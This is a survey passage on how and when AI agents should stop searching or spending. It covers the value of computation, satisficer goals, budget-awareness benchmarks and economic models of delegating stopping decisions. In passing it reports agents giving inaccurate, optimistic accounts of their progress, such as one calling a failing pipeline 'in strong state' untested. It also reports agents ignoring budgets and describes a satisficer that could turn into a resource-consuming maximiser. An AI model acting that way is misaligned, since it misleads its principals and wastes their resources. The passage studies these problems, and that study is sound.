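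By this measure, a computation that cannot change what the agent does is a waste.

To calculate the exact value of a computation, an agent would have to consider every computation that might follow it. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), therefore valued each computation as if it were the last. This one-step method is enough in the quote example, but they showed that it is not right in general. It still worked well in the board game Othello, where their program easily beat one that used a standard search method and examined far fewer positions than that program did.

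As with the tools in Feng and colleagues' study, the method can stop too early when one computation is useless without another. Suppose the agent already has a quote that saves 72. A second supplier's offer comes with two long annexes, and the agent must spend 2 to read each. The offer saves 100 if neither annex contains extra charges, and 40 otherwise. Each annex has a 50% chance of containing no extra charges.

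Before the agent reads anything, the offer is worth 55 on average. If the first annex is clean, the offer is worth 70, which is still less than 72. Reading one annex therefore can't change the agent's choice, so the one-step method values reading it at −2 and stops. But both annexes have a one-in-four chance of being clean, in which case the firm would gain 28. If the agent reads the second annex only when the first is clean, it gains 7 and spends 3 on average, so it should have started reading.

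Looking further ahead brings back the original problem, because the best sequence of computations is usually too hard to calculate. In 2018, Griffiths, Lieder and colleagues proposed that a program could learn an approximate rule in advance. They used the fact that the value of the information from a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of knowing everything. For the first annex, these limits are 0 and 7, before any deduction for reading it, and the correct figure is 6. The program can then apply the rule with little computation, but its designers still have to decide how long to train it.

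The regress argument therefore shows that someone or something outside the calculation must set a limit, but not that the principal must set it. A designer's decision to look one step ahead is enough to end the regress, as is a habit from training, a software default or a supplier's cap.

The argument that the principal must be involved also assumes that only the principal knows what the result is worth. This is often true, because the value of a computation depends on how much the principal gains from a better action and loses from delay, and the agent cannot discover either by thinking for longer. But this is a reason to ask the principal for those values rather than for the limit. A firm could tell its agent how much it values savings and avoiding delay, and let the agent or its designer decide when to stop.

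### Whether a satisficer is restrained

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a satisficer may not be safer than a maximiser, even though its goal specifies how much is enough. An AI system with the goal of making at least a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, so it has a reason to keep checking or to make more. One of Simon's procedures has a similar difficulty, because it requires finding an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

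In the quote example, suppose the agent has a quote that saves 85, but there is a 10% chance that the supplier will not honor it, which would cost the firm 60. Each check costs 2 and halves this risk. The first check lowers the expected loss from 6 to 3, so the firm should want it. The second lowers it by only another 1.5, less than the check costs. But if the agent's goal is to maximize the chance of meeting the target, every check helps. After ten checks it has spent 20 and reduced the risk to about one in 10,000, and it still has a reason to continue.

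Such an agent is a maximiser. Like a firm that wants only 70, it gets a payoff of either 1 or 0, and it maximises its chance of getting the 1. An agent that follows the house seller's rule instead stops searching when a find appears to reach the level, because extra certainty serves no purpose for it. Whether a satisficer is restrained therefore depends on whether "good enough" describes its goal or its stopping rule.

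Behavior that looks like a search for certainty can have other causes. In Liu and Wang's study, the small model that never stopped probing security alerts was probably just bad at judging when to stop.

A principal could tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure it has met its target. This ends the checking but does not limit what the agent does to become 95% sure. An agent with a target of saving 80 could spend 2,000 querying a thousand suppliers at once. It would almost certainly meet its target, and the firm would lose far more than it saved. The researcher Stuart Armstrong made the related point in 2011 that nothing in a satisficer's goal stops it from turning itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would probably meet the target too.

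The usual reply is that a principal should limit the effort as well as the target. For example, the firm could ask for a saving of 80 and allow the agent to spend at most 20. That pays for ten queries, which may not find such a saving, so the firm should also say what the agent should do then, such as accept the best quote so far. The limit has to cover checks as well as queries, and the agent's token use as well as its outside payments. Otherwise an agent that can't pay for another reference could use its tokens to reread the contract.

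Simon Dima, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed "aspiration-based" agents along these lines. In their 2024 paper, the user sets an acceptable range for the expected value of each of several quantities. An agent that has to bring the expected saving to 80 gains nothing by becoming more certain of that saving. The user can also set a range for spending. Many plans usually satisfy such a request, so the agent can choose among them on other grounds, such as safety. The agent must estimate the expected values well, though. If it underestimates what its queries cost, it can choose a plan that seems to stay within the range and still overspend.

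## Budget awareness: how well agents judge their own spending

Budget awareness is an agent's ability to estimate, partway through a task, how much more it would have to spend to continue and how likely it is to succeed. An agent needs this ability if it decides for itself when to stop.

In the quote example, these estimates are easy. With a threshold of 80, the agent should always expect to need five more queries. If a hard cap leaves it only three, its chance of reaching 80 is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In most tasks the agent isn't given such probabilities, so it has to judge from what has happened so far.

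Budget awareness is different from both skill at the task and obedience to a limit. A programmer can be good at fixing bugs but bad at estimating how long a fix will take. An agent that always stops after one query will never exceed a budget of ten, but it does so without considering the budget.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, tested this second difference by giving agents questions with a price list and a budget. A local keyword search cost 18 units and a "deep research" tool cost 260. For 115 of the questions, only deep research could reach the answer, at a total cost of about 322. GPT-5.4 never used the tool on these questions when its budget was too small, at 202, and used it on only three when its budget was 644. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. It used deep research on 1.4% of them with a budget of 240,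 and on 19.4% with a budget of 480. Wu and colleagues conclude that staying within a budget is different from adjusting decisions to it.

### Asking for a forecast at every step

The most detailed study of budget awareness is BAGEN. Lin and colleagues recorded an agent's whole run, including its spending at each step. They then showed the same model the first step of its run, then the first two, and so on until just before the end. Each time, they included a summary of its spending so far and asked whether it could still finish within a stated limit. The model had to answer with a range for the remaining spending or with the word "impossible". Because they knew how each run had ended, they could score every forecast. Asking afterwards also kept spending on forecasts separate from spending on the task.

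They used four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid.
- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer.
- SWE-bench, a set of real software faults.
- The simulated warehouse described earlier, which uses sales data from a real electronics distributor.

The researchers set cash targets and limits that half of the warehouse runs met, because a run does not simply succeed or fail. The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

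The models' ranges usually missed the true cost. Of the twenty pairs of model and environment, only Gemini in the warehouse gave ranges that contained the true cost at least half the time. In all twenty pairs, the ranges were too low more often than too high. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

Some misses are unavoidable. In the quote example, a range must run from 1 to 11 queries to be right nine times out of ten. The researchers asked for ranges as tight as possible and did not say how often they had to be right, so a low hit rate doesn't prove poor judgment. Whether the misses are mostly too high or too low is better evidence of how well an agent judges. An agent that always forecast the average of five more queries would be too high 59% of the time and too low only 33% of the time, because a few very long searches raise the average. Unpredictable resource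 use therefore doesn't necessarily lead to forecasts that are mostly too low.

The models that were best at the tasks were not always the best forecasters. On Search-R1, Opus answered 75.8% of the questions correctly, but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet answered fewer questions correctly (71.1%), but its ranges contained the true cost more often (36.5%). Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation, about 0.35, between task success and forecast quality. They give the same figure for several different pairs of measures, so it is only a rough guide.

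The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of their forecasts still rated success as possible after 60% of the budget had been used. This share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Seeing more of a run did not reliably improve their forecasts. Including later forecasts raised Gemini's score for predicting success on Sokoban by 21.9 points but lowered Qwen's on SWE-bench by 12.5.

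Other researchers have found similar optimism. Bai and colleagues asked coding agents to predict their token use before starting, and the predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compares coding agents' estimated chances of success with their actual success rates, which were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three overestimated, both before and after the work. In one example, the estimate rose from 72% at the start to 78% midway.

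Such optimism may last because an agent that doesn't check its progress has little evidence with which to correct its forecasts. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent working on a long machine-learning task wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. It made such statements after changing code or starting a job, without first testing whether the change had worked.

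### Stopping when the agent says "impossible"

Even a late warning can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The results varied greatly between environments.

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, lowest to highest model | Forecasts that wrongly said "impossible" in runs that succeeded |
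|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

The warehouse task, where half the runs were failures by design, had the largest savings and the most false alarms. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall saving, but its savings varied widely by task. On failed runs, it saved 91% of the tokens in the warehouse, 20% on SWE-bench and none on Search-R1. The SWE-bench results are encouraging because they included no false alarms, though each model had only 64 runs. All of these savings are before subtracting the tokens used to ask for a forecast after every step.

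The rule's net benefit depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 40 out of 100 runs fail and cost $1 each, and the rule saves $20 of that $40. If it also ends three runs that would have succeeded, the firm gains only if each success is worth less than about $6.67.

### Showing the agent a meter

A simpler idea is to show the agent its spending and let it adjust. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) describes several attempts. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so its conclusion that control belongs outside the agent suits its commercial interests, but the experiments are still informative.

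In one study, researchers had GPT-5.4 fix software faults with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. They added a live count of the tokens used and remaining, and warned that exceeding the budget would fail the task. In over 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget, and the counter had no meaningful effect on success or spending. Grading the agent on token efficiency had no visible effect either. The researchers then gave it a tool for requesting more budget, which it never used in over 5,000 turns.

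Finally, Ramp made the agent choose between stopping and continuing when it reached its limit. The agent approved more budget 97% of the time when that was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally, so its choice depended partly on wording. Ramp does not report how many of those extensions led to a fix, so we can't tell whether 79% was too high. The agent also had instructions to finish the task and, as Ramp points out, no real incentive to stop.

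A more controlled experiment also found no benefit from telling an agent its budget. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repair 136 short programs four times under each condition. Their cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts. Some agents received a sentence stating the budget, some received an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and some received neither.

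| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap itself lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens per repair to about a twelfth. Stating the budget seemed to raise the success rate by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, but the irrelevant sentence raised it by 7.2. Without that comparison, the researchers might have concluded that the agent was using the budget information. A countdown on every turn did no better than an irrelevant line either.

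An agent with two attempts has little to plan, though, so knowing the budget might matter more in longer tasks. Nabi and colleagues also suggest that a limit on actions might be more useful to an agent than one on tokens, because it can count its actions exactly.

### Asking another model to decide

Ramp's researchers also tried a separate model as a controller. When the coding agent reached its limit, the controller received the task and a snapshot of the work so far, such as the files changed and tests run, but not the agent's own assessment of its progress. Approving more budget scored 1 if the agent went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while refusing always scored ½. The controller should therefore have approved whenever the chance of success was above 50%.

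The researchers tested six models as controllers on 100 stopped runs, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. They then varied the information each controller received. The table shows how often each controller's decision was right.

| Information added to the snapshot | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 49% | 65% | 54% | 55% | 67% |
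| The true chance of success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct advice from "a colleague" | 98% | 84% | 100% | 98% | 64% | 90% |
| Wrong advice from "a colleague" | 6% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 52% | 34% |

With only the snapshot, four of the six models did about as well as random guessing. Ramp's figures imply that these four approved more budget 53% to 59% of the time, although Ramp says they did so in almost every case. Their main problem was therefore that they could not tell which runs would succeed, rather than that they approved too often.

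Every controller made the right decision when given the true chance of success. Comparing that chance with 50% is easy, so the hard part was estimating it. Giving the decision to a separate model does not solve this problem, though it removes the coding agent's incentive to keep its own run going.

The effect of advice is harder to interpret. A controller that is right 55% of the time has good reason to listen to a colleague, and the controller wasn't told how reliable this colleague was. But warning it that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. A coding agent's own account of its progress may sway a controller in the same way, and such accounts tend to be optimistic.

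### Methods that help agents use a budget

Telling agents about their budget has worked better in web search. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a tracker that showed agents how many searches and page visits they had left and advised them on what to do at each budget level. The tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. Without it, the agents had been stopping too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 of its 100 permitted searches on one set of difficult questions, because it judged that it had found an answer or was stuck.

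On those questions, Gemini answered 12.8% correctly with the tracker and a limit of ten calls per tool, about the same as without the tracker and with a limit of 100, but at 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. With a limit of ten in both cases, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and the cost from 5.2 cents to 6.8, so it helped partly by leading the agent to spend more. Liu and colleagues also compared the tracker with no message at all, so some of the small gain could come from the extra text, as it did in the program-repair experiment.

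Their fuller system, called BATS, also plans its searches and checks its answers. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it raised Gemini's accuracy on the same questions from 12.6% to 24.6%. Part of the gain came from starting new attempts after it had accepted an answer. When it stopped at the first answer it accepted, its accuracy was 18.7%.

Another approach is to give the agent the probabilities it needs. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a version of Weitzman's boxes. One of three boxes contains a prize, and the agent can either check a box or choose one. Each check shrinks the prize. If a check leaves 80% of the prize's value, the agent should choose a box once it is more than 80% sure it contains the prize, and otherwise check the most likely one. The model followed the best policy in 94% of games when given the probabilities and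 23% when not. The low score without them is not surprising, because the best policy depends on the probabilities.

Real tasks don't come with known probabilities, so Ding and colleagues estimated them. For factual questions, they asked the model how confident it was that it could answer without searching, then used its past answers to correct its stated confidence. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. The corrected figures helped the model decide when to search, and its average score, which included a penalty for searching, rose from 0.283 to 0.293. On a task about reading data files, supplying estimated probabilities during training raised the score from 0.259 to 0.268. Better probabilities clearly changed the model's choices, but the gains in these more realistic tasks were small.

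Software can also do the budgeting. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, had a model explore several lines of search as branches of a tree. The model scores each step by how much it adds to what is already known, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The software then chooses which branch to extend. The chance of choosing a branch is proportional to

*V*^(1/*r*),

where *V* is the branch's score and *r* is the fraction of the budget that remains. Suppose two branches score 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, the software chooses the better one 67% of the time. With a quarter left, it chooses it 94% of the time. It therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branch as the budget runs out.

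Li and colleagues compared their method with running the whole task several times and taking the most common answer. With the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, their method got 33.8% of answers exactly right using at most five tool calls, compared with 33.4% for repeated runs using up to 20. At a limit of ten calls, the tree with scores but no budget rule reached 30.9%, and adding the rule raised this to 38.8%. The formula determined how the remaining budget changed the model's choices, so the model never had to judge this itself.

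*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built on this method. Its controller roughly approximates the value of computation by estimating how much value per unit of budget the agent would get from searching again, splitting up the question or answering now. After the search, a second stage corrects the answer only if the change looks safe, for example when a yes-or-no answer is reversed. With Qwen3-32B and a limit of two tool calls and 300 tokens, this approach raised a standard measure of answer accuracy by 5.7% to 18.4% relative to Li and colleagues' method. Removing the penalty for spending when the budget was low hurt performance most. Results with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, were mixed, and extra budget sometimes made answers worse.

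All of these search methods except Ding and colleagues' take the budget as given and try to get more correct answers from it. BATS and the tree search by Li and colleagues usually run until they use up their budgets. They are useful to a principal who has already chosen a good budget, but they do not help choose one.

### Letting agents set their own budgets

An agent with the habits that BAGEN found would be bad at setting its own budget. It would ask for too little at the start, and when that ran out it would usually believe it was nearly finished. The agent that overestimates each quote's saving by 10 behaves like this because it always expects to need half the queries it really needs. Each extension it asked for would look modest, so a principal who judged each request separately might approve far more spending than the search was worth.

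Training could improve some of these judgments. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded Sokoban runs to judge whether success was still possible. Before training, it was right in 25.5% of cases and recognized only 4.7% of the impossible ones. After training on examples with the correct answers, it was right about 90% of the time.

Estimating the remaining cost was harder. The share of estimated ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A model can always raise this share by giving wider ranges. One version's ranges contained the true cost 97% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 183%. Results also varied between tasks. After similar training, the ranges contained the true cost 78.5% of the time in the warehouse task and 56.7% on Search-R1, but never on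 SWE-bench.

These skills did not transfer well. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their trained score when forecasting on another. A firm that runs thousands of similar quote searches could train an agent on its own records, but that training may not help with an unfamiliar research problem. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows that a cheap predictor separate from the agent can also estimate the token cost of a new coding task.

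Rewarding a model for using less of its budget may not be enough. In the file-reading task, Ding and colleagues trained a model with a reward that fell with every test and every attempt to run code. The model learned to always run tests first, even when trying the code directly would have reduced the reward less. It adapted to the size of these penalties only when it also received estimates of the likely file format. Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without earlier training on correct answers could fail completely, with the model answering "impossible" every time.

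Newer models may already do better. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and the most recent, by Nabi and colleagues, used small open models. BAGEN also ran its models with little or no reasoning before each answer. This could matter a great deal, since the small model in the box game followed the best policy in only 20% of games when it had the odds but could not reason first. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 based its stopping decisions partly on evidence, which is a modest sign of progress.

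Better forecasts of its own spending would make an agent a more useful adviser on its budget, even if the firm kept the final decision. But the agent could not work out from those forecasts what the result was worth to the firm.

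## Authority over stopping when agent and principal want different things

An agent that forecasts its spending perfectly can still stop at the wrong point if it weighs costs differently from the firm it works for. Suppose each query costs the firm 2, but the agent acts as if it cost 0.5. The agent then holds out for a saving of at least 90 instead of 80. It sends ten queries on average instead of five, and accepts an average saving of 95. The firm pays an average of 20 for the queries, so it nets 75 on average instead of 80.

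This agent has a late bias, meaning it tends to prefer stopping later than its principal would. An agent with an early bias prefers to stop sooner. If such an agent acts as if each query cost 8, perhaps because its training penalised long runs, it accepts any saving of at least 60. It then sends only 2.5 queries on average, which cost the firm 5, but the average saving is only 80, so the firm again nets 75. The two biases do the same harm, although the early agent's threshold is twice as far from the firm's best threshold of 80 as the late agent's.

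In this example the firm can tell the agent to stop at 80. The problem is harder when the agent also knows something the firm doesn't, such as how promising this search is. The firm then needs the agent's advice to find the right stopping point, and the agent's bias may distort that advice.

### An agent that knows the right time

Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) analyse this problem in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*. In one of their examples, an oil company must decide when to drill a well. Everyone can see the oil price, *X*, but only the regional manager knows how much oil the well holds, *θ*. Drilling costs *I*, so the company gains *θX* − *I*. The manager gains that amount plus *b*, a private benefit from drilling, or a private cost if *b* is negative.

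If the company knew *θ*, it would drill when the price first reached

*X*_P = *kI*/*θ*.

The manager would prefer to drill when it first reached

*X*_A = *k*(*I* − *b*)/*θ*.

*k* is greater than 1 because waiting for a higher price can be profitable. Its size depends on the discount rate and on how the price moves. A positive *b* lowers the manager's threshold, so the manager drills too early, and a negative *b* raises it. In one of the paper's illustrations, *I* is 1, *b* is −0.25 and *k* is about 1.92. For a well with *θ* = 0.5, the company would drill at a price of 3.84 and the manager at 4.79.

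Suppose first that the company can commit to a rule in advance but can't pay the manager. Among rules that set a price threshold for each report, the best one lets the manager choose any threshold up to a limit. If *θ* is equally likely to be anything from 0.15 to 1, that limit is a price of about 9.6. Managers whose wells have a *θ* of at least 0.25 drill when they like. Managers of poorer wells would wait for a higher price, but the company makes them drill at 9.6. If the manager is biased toward drilling early, the rule sets a minimum price instead of a maximum. If the bias is too large (beyond about 0.74 in either direction here), the company does best to ignore the manager and choose a price itself.

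### Why listening works in one direction only

A firm that can't bind itself in advance may be tempted to overrule the manager once it learns what the manager knows. Grenadier and colleagues use a simpler example, restated here in hours, to show why this matters for one bias and not the other. The right time to end an agent's run is equally likely to be any moment from hour 8 to hour 16. The agent knows the right time from the start, but the firm does not. The firm's loss is the square of the number of hours by which the run ends early or late.

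Suppose the agent wants every run to end an hour after the right time. If the firm asks for the right time at the start, the agent has a reason to exaggerate, because a firm that believed an honest answer would stop an hour earlier than the agent wants. In equilibrium, the agent can credibly give only a rough answer, equivalent to "sooner" or "later".

The firm does better if it lets the run continue until the agent recommends stopping. The agent does so at its own preferred time. If that is hour 12, the firm can work out that the right time was hour 11. Since it can't go back and waiting longer would only make things worse, the firm stops at once, which is when the agent wanted to stop.

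If hour 15 arrives without a recommendation to stop, the firm stops the run anyway. The right time must then be between hours 14 and 16, so stopping at hour 15 misses it by half an hour on average, while waiting for the recommendation would end the run an hour late. This gives the same outcome as the best rule the firm could have committed to, so handing over authority would gain it nothing.

Now suppose the agent wants every run to end one hour before the right time. If it recommends stopping at hour 10, the firm works out that the right time is hour 11 and waits. An agent that expects this has a reason to recommend an even earlier time, and the firm has a reason to discount its advice, so again the firm can believe only a rough message. The table shows the firm's average loss in this example under each arrangement.

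| Arrangement | Agent prefers one hour late | Agent prefers one hour early |
|---|---|---|
| The firm decides without asking | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| The firm asks once, at the start | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| The firm keeps authority and listens throughout | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| The agent has authority throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The agent has authority only up to hour 15 (late bias) or only from hour 9 (early bias) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

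Under early bias, delegation helps because it prevents the firm from second-guessing the agent. Here, giving the agent full authority is better than listening to its advice if the bias is less than about 2.3 hours. In the oil model too, full delegation is better when the early bias is small and worse when it is large. Delegating at the right moment does at least as well as full delegation or listening, and matches the best rule under commitment.

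This kind of delegation may be hard to achieve with software, because a firm can often resume a run that its agent has ended. If the firm does so whenever it disagrees, it has not really given up authority. It is much harder to overrule an employee who has already signed a contract or launched a product.

Only the difference between the two sides' preferences matters, and the biased party can be the one in charge. Grenadier and colleagues point out that an impatient manager with authority will think an unbiased agent wants to stop too late. The agent can wait to recommend stopping until the right time for the organisation, and the manager will then follow the recommendation.

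### Ending something instead of starting it

Ending a search is more like closing a plant than starting a project such as drilling a well. Grenadier and colleagues examine plant closures in their paper's online appendix. A company that closes a plant gets its salvage value but gives up the income from keeping it open, so it should close the plant once the value of that income falls far enough. A local manager who dreads relocating would wait for that value to fall further.

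The result is the same. When the manager recommends closing, the company realises that it should already have closed the plant and does so immediately. Grenadier and colleagues only summarise this version, in which the salvage value can be as low as zero. It works as long as the manager's private cost is less than half the company's gain from salvage. If the manager wants to close early, honest advice of this kind breaks down again. The reasoning applies whether the decision starts something or ends it, because it depends on the fact that time runs only forwards, and a firm can't recover the tokens and fees that a search has already used.

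Horner and Skrzypacz, in a 2016 survey of research on learning and experimentation, give a similar example and reach the same conclusion. They also note that a firm with a late-biased agent may not get the good outcome, because there are other equilibria, including one in which the agent's messages mean nothing and the firm ignores them.

### A deadline that moves

The agent in these examples knows the right time from the start. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016), neither side knows whether a project is good, but the agent starts with a better estimate. A good project produces successes at random times, and both sides see every result. As in the search for a bug that may not exist, each stretch without a success makes the project look worse.

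The agent values a success more than the principal does, so it wants to experiment for longer. In the simplest case, where a bad project never succeeds, each side would stop when the probability that the project is good falls to

*p** = *r* / (*r* + (*λ* + *r*)*η*).

Here *r* is the discount rate and *λ* is the rate at which a good project produces successes. *η* is the net gain from working on a good project, divided by the payoff from a safe alternative. A higher *η* lowers *p**, so the agent gives up at a lower probability than the principal.

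Suppose a good project succeeds once every four weeks on average, and the firm would give up when the probability that the project is good falls to 20%. The agent's *η* is 1.5 times the firm's, so it would give up at about 14%. The firm doesn't know the agent's initial estimate, only that it is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 70%. Guo's best rule is then to let the agent stop whenever it likes during the first 7.2 weeks, and to end the project after 7.2 weeks if it hasn't succeeded.

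| Agent's initial estimate | When the firm would stop, in weeks | When the agent would stop | When the project ends under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 70% | 8.9 | 10.6 | 7.2 |

Pessimistic agents are free to choose when to stop, and they continue for 1.6 weeks too long. The rule limits the optimistic ones, and the most optimistic agent has to stop almost two weeks before the firm would have stopped with the same information. The firm would like to give that agent more time, but then any agent could get more time by claiming to be optimistic.

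In this simple case, a single success proves that the project is good, so the deadline disappears. If successes are only encouraging, each one extends the deadline. Guo describes how the firm can calculate the extension without knowing the agent's real estimate. In this example, the firm starts from 50%, the estimate at which the deadline only just matters, and updates it after each result. The firm ends the project when the updated estimate falls to 14%, the agent's own limit.

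The firm also has no reason to go back on this rule. At 7.2 weeks, only agents whose initial estimates were between 50% and 70% are still working. Those estimates average 60%, and a firm with an estimate of 60% would choose to stop at that point. Guo mentions Google Wave as a real example of such a deadline. Google cancelled it in August 2010 after it missed a goal set by executives.

Guo's rule is optimal only under a condition on how the agent's estimates are distributed, which this example satisfies. The firm will keep to the rule willingly only if the agent prefers to stop late. Horner and Skrzypacz report that Guo found that when the agent prefers to stop early, the firm would want to break the best rule partway through.

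### Payments for stopping

The principal cannot pay the agent in either model. Grenadier and colleagues tested whether this matters by allowing the company to pay a lump sum at the time of drilling to a manager who wanted to drill later than the company did. The best payment was always too small to remove the conflict. When the manager's bias was small enough, the best payment was zero, because delay cost the company less than the payment would.

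In *Optimal Stopping with Private Information*, Kruse and Strack (2015) ask what a principal can achieve with payments if it sees only when the agent stops, not what the agent has found. In one example, an unemployment agency wants a worker to accept certain job offers but can't see the offers. The agency can base benefits only on how long the worker has been unemployed.

They find that payments of this kind can produce every cutoff rule and no other rule. A cutoff rule stops as soon as the value of the current position reaches a threshold, which may change over time. The result assumes that the agent gains less by continuing when the current position is better.

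In the quote example, suppose the agent counts 0.5 per query, the firm wants it to stop at 80, and the limit is 20 queries. The firm can offer a bonus of 1.5 for each unused query. When the best saving so far is 80, one more query raises it by 2 on average. The agent counts 0.5 for that query and forfeits a 1.5 bonus, which also totals 2, so it is indifferent at 80, continues below it and stops above it. The firm doesn't need to see any quotes. For the early-biased agent, which counts 8 per query, the firm would instead have to pay 6 for each query sent.

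No payment of this kind could make the agent stop at 70 but continue at 75, because the agent has less to gain by continuing at 75. This is rarely a serious limitation, since most sensible stopping rules are cutoff rules. Rothschild's two markets, where the firm should accept a saving of 50 but reject one of 60, are an exception. But they also fall outside Kruse and Strack's assumption, because finding a saving of 60 gives the firm reason to expect more from the next supplier.

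Kruse and Strack's later paper, *An Inverse Optimal Stopping Problem for Diffusion Processes* (2017), extends the result to continuous time. In their example, a venture capitalist wants a company to shut down once there is a 60% chance that it has become unprofitable. The entrepreneur, who alone can judge that chance, would rather keep the company running. A suitable payment that depends only on the stopping date makes the entrepreneur stop at 60%.

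The principal can always get its preferred cutoff rule in this way if it doesn't mind what the payments cost. If it wants to limit those payments, it may deliberately choose a worse rule. In the model in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016), a profit-maximising principal typically induces low-ability agents to stop inefficiently early.

### What could stand in for payment

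These payments change behavior because the agent wants money, but a language model that collects quotes has no use for a bonus. The closest equivalent is the reward developers use in training. A penalty of 1.5 for each query has the same form as Kruse and Strack's payment, and a model that learned to maximize the total would stop at 80.

This approach has two problems. First, models don't always learn the trade-off set by the reward. Ding and colleagues found that their model settled into a fixed habit of testing first. Second, the supplier usually does the training, but the firm knows what a query costs it. A penalty that suits one customer could bias another customer's agent.

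A firm can instead state a price in its instructions, for example by telling the agent to count each query as costing 2. The agent gains nothing by complying, so this isn't a payment. The instruction works if the agent follows it and can do the calculation, in which case the bias came only from a lack of information. The coding agents that ignored their budgets in Ramp's experiments are a reason for caution.

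When the agent is a business that sells the work of AI agents, the payment is actual money. Charging by the token rewards the seller for stopping late, whereas a contract based on Kruse and Strack's result would pay it less the longer the search took. The buyer would need to know the seller's costs to set the rate, and would still have to check that the seller had not invented a good quote.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI agents

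These results assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. With AI agents, even the direction of that bias can be unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, stopped too early in Liu, Wang and colleagues' tests but bought unnecessary research in Wu and colleagues' tests. The smaller models in Zhang and colleagues' study mostly waited for the last permitted action, so a firm that measured their bias under one limit would have misjudged it under another.

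If the firm knows the size of the agent's bias, not knowing its direction may not matter much. In the hours example, the firm could let the agent stop at any time from hour 9 to hour 15. An agent biased toward stopping late never wants to stop before hour 9, and one biased toward stopping early never wants to continue past hour 15. The firm's average loss is therefore 0.83 in both cases, provided it doesn't restart an agent that stops early.

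The firm also needs to know how likely each stopping time is to be the right one. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) constructs a rule for a principal who doesn't know this, in which the agent chooses freely below a cap that the principal draws at random. Randomising would be easy in software, but a firm might find it hard to explain a random cap to whoever approves the bills.

The agent must also know something useful. Otherwise, the firm in the hours example should stop at hour 12 without asking for its recommendation. AI agents tend to be optimistic about their own progress, so a recommendation to continue may be weak evidence about the task. But they see every quote and test result, and a firm may learn more from these than from the agent's opinion of them.

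An agent usually learns this information during the search rather than before it. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) studies an agent that begins as uninformed as the principal, learns in private, and would rather invest immediately than keep learning. If the principal invested as soon as the agent reported good news, the agent would report good news immediately, whether or not it had any. The principal therefore promises to act on good news only after a delay, and shortens the delay as time passes. In the paper's illustration, good news today leads to investment in five days, and good news tomorrow leads to investment four and a half days after that. One more day of learning then delays the investment by only half a day, so the agent is willing to keep learning. The principal may also set a deadline at which it invests even without good news.

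A coding agent that would rather declare a bug fixed than keep testing is in a similar position. But the firm can often run the tests itself, so it doesn't need a delay to keep the agent honest. The delays matter more for claims that are hard to check, such as a claim to have read all the relevant research.

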